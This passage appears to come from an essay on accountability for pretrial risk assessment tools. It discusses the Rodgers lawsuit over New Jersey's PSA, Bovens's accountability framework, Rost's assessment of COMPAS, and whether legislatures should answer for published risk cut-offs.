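Police in New Jersey arrested a man named Jules Black for possessing a gun despite an earlier felony conviction, and he was free the next day. Three days after his release, in April 2017, he allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers, who was 26. Christian's mother, June Rodgers, sued the foundation that had developed the PSA, arguing that the tool was a defective product. According to her complaint, the court had released Black because he had a low PSA score.

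In 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the case. It held that the PSA is information and recommendations, not a product, and that the constitutional protection of speech shields it from this kind of liability. It added that a judge's freedom to reject the recommendation is always an obstacle to proving that the PSA caused the harm. *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), an announcement by Arnold Ventures, the foundation's successor, quotes the court's statement that the tool "merely informs" the judge. An appeal court agreed in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020) that the PSA is not a product, but Judge Krause's opinion does not consider causation and is not binding precedent.

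The ruling may well be correct under one state's product liability law. In practice, it meant that the foundation did not have to defend the formula, partly because a judge had made the release decision. The judge, in turn, has broad immunity from damages. Rodgers had also sued two state officials, but they dropped out of the case. One of her complaints was that the PSA does not count gun possession, and no one ever had to explain that omission at a hearing.

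Bovens sets out several ways to assign responsibility when many people contribute to a decision. A court or other forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, as Spain's National Court did when it ordered the Interior Ministry to compensate Raquel's family. It can also hold each person responsible for their own contribution. That approach suits risk scores because the contributions are fairly easy to separate. The designers can answer for the formula, the agency for the cut-off and the judge for applying them to the defendant.

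Few courts have a procedure for the first two. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies Bovens's conditions to COMPAS and rates its accountability "strained", the third of four grades. Trade secrecy restricts access to information, neither the vendor nor the jurisdiction has to justify errors before an organised forum, and nobody systematically collects or investigates reports of mistakes. Rost calls the gap "institutional, not epistemic", meaning that people could understand and audit the tool but no institution requires them to. Rost rates accountability for AI medical devices in the United States as strong, where the regulator reviews them before sale, keeps a database of harmful incidents and can order recalls.

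Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings, and overstates one detail in writing that defendants cannot contest the tool's inputs, since Loomis could dispute the answers in his report. The main diagnosis still seems right, and the Rodgers case suggests that it applies beyond COMPAS. The PSA's formula was public, but disclosure gave Rodgers no forum to question its designers.

### When a legislature should answer

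A published cut-off can shift some responsibility to legislators, whom voters can remove. Any cut-off trades undeserved "high" labels against reoffending by people with lower labels. Judges make the same trade when they decide case by case, but nobody states it. The real gain from a published cut-off is that legislators who vote for it can be made to defend it.

New Jersey's reform had unusually direct public support, because voters approved the constitutional amendment that replaced the general right to bail. The legislature set the new procedures. But Bovens defines accountability as looking back at what officials have done, so a vote held in advance counts as participation instead. Voters can hold legislators to account later, but only if the state publishes how many people it detained at each score and how many of those it released missed court or committed a crime.

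The gain also depends on who chose the cut-off. Kentucky's legislature wrote its recommendation into law, so voters knew whom to blame. Elsewhere a local committee or a ministry makes the choice. Bovens describes democratic accountability as a chain in which voters question their representatives, who question ministers, who question civil servants. If legislators never ask the committee about its cut-off, voting those legislators out is unlikely to change it.

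Judges may resist handing over this responsibility. The US Congress created federal sentencing guidelines through a 1984 law because it believed similar offenders were getting very different sentences. According to *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines*, many federal judges objected to losing discretion, and more than a hundred district courts struck the law down. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1989. The judges had an interest in keeping their power, but their objection also had merit because Congress was limiting their discretion over defendants it had not met.

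A legislature can pursue consistency without deciding every case. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* finds that state guidelines, some of them voluntary, can help shorten sentences and narrow differences between judges and between racial groups. Such guidelines let the legislature answer for the general policy while the judge explains why it suits the defendant.

Elections protect defendants poorly. Defendants are a small group, and in many states a felony conviction takes away the right to vote, at least for a time. Legislators, like judges, are also more likely to lose votes over a bad release than over needless detention. The cost of full jails pushed Kentucky's lawmakers towards a lenient cut-off, but defendants elsewhere cannot count on the same pressure. A defendant who thinks the cut-off is unjust still needs a court that can review both the rule and its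 use in his case.
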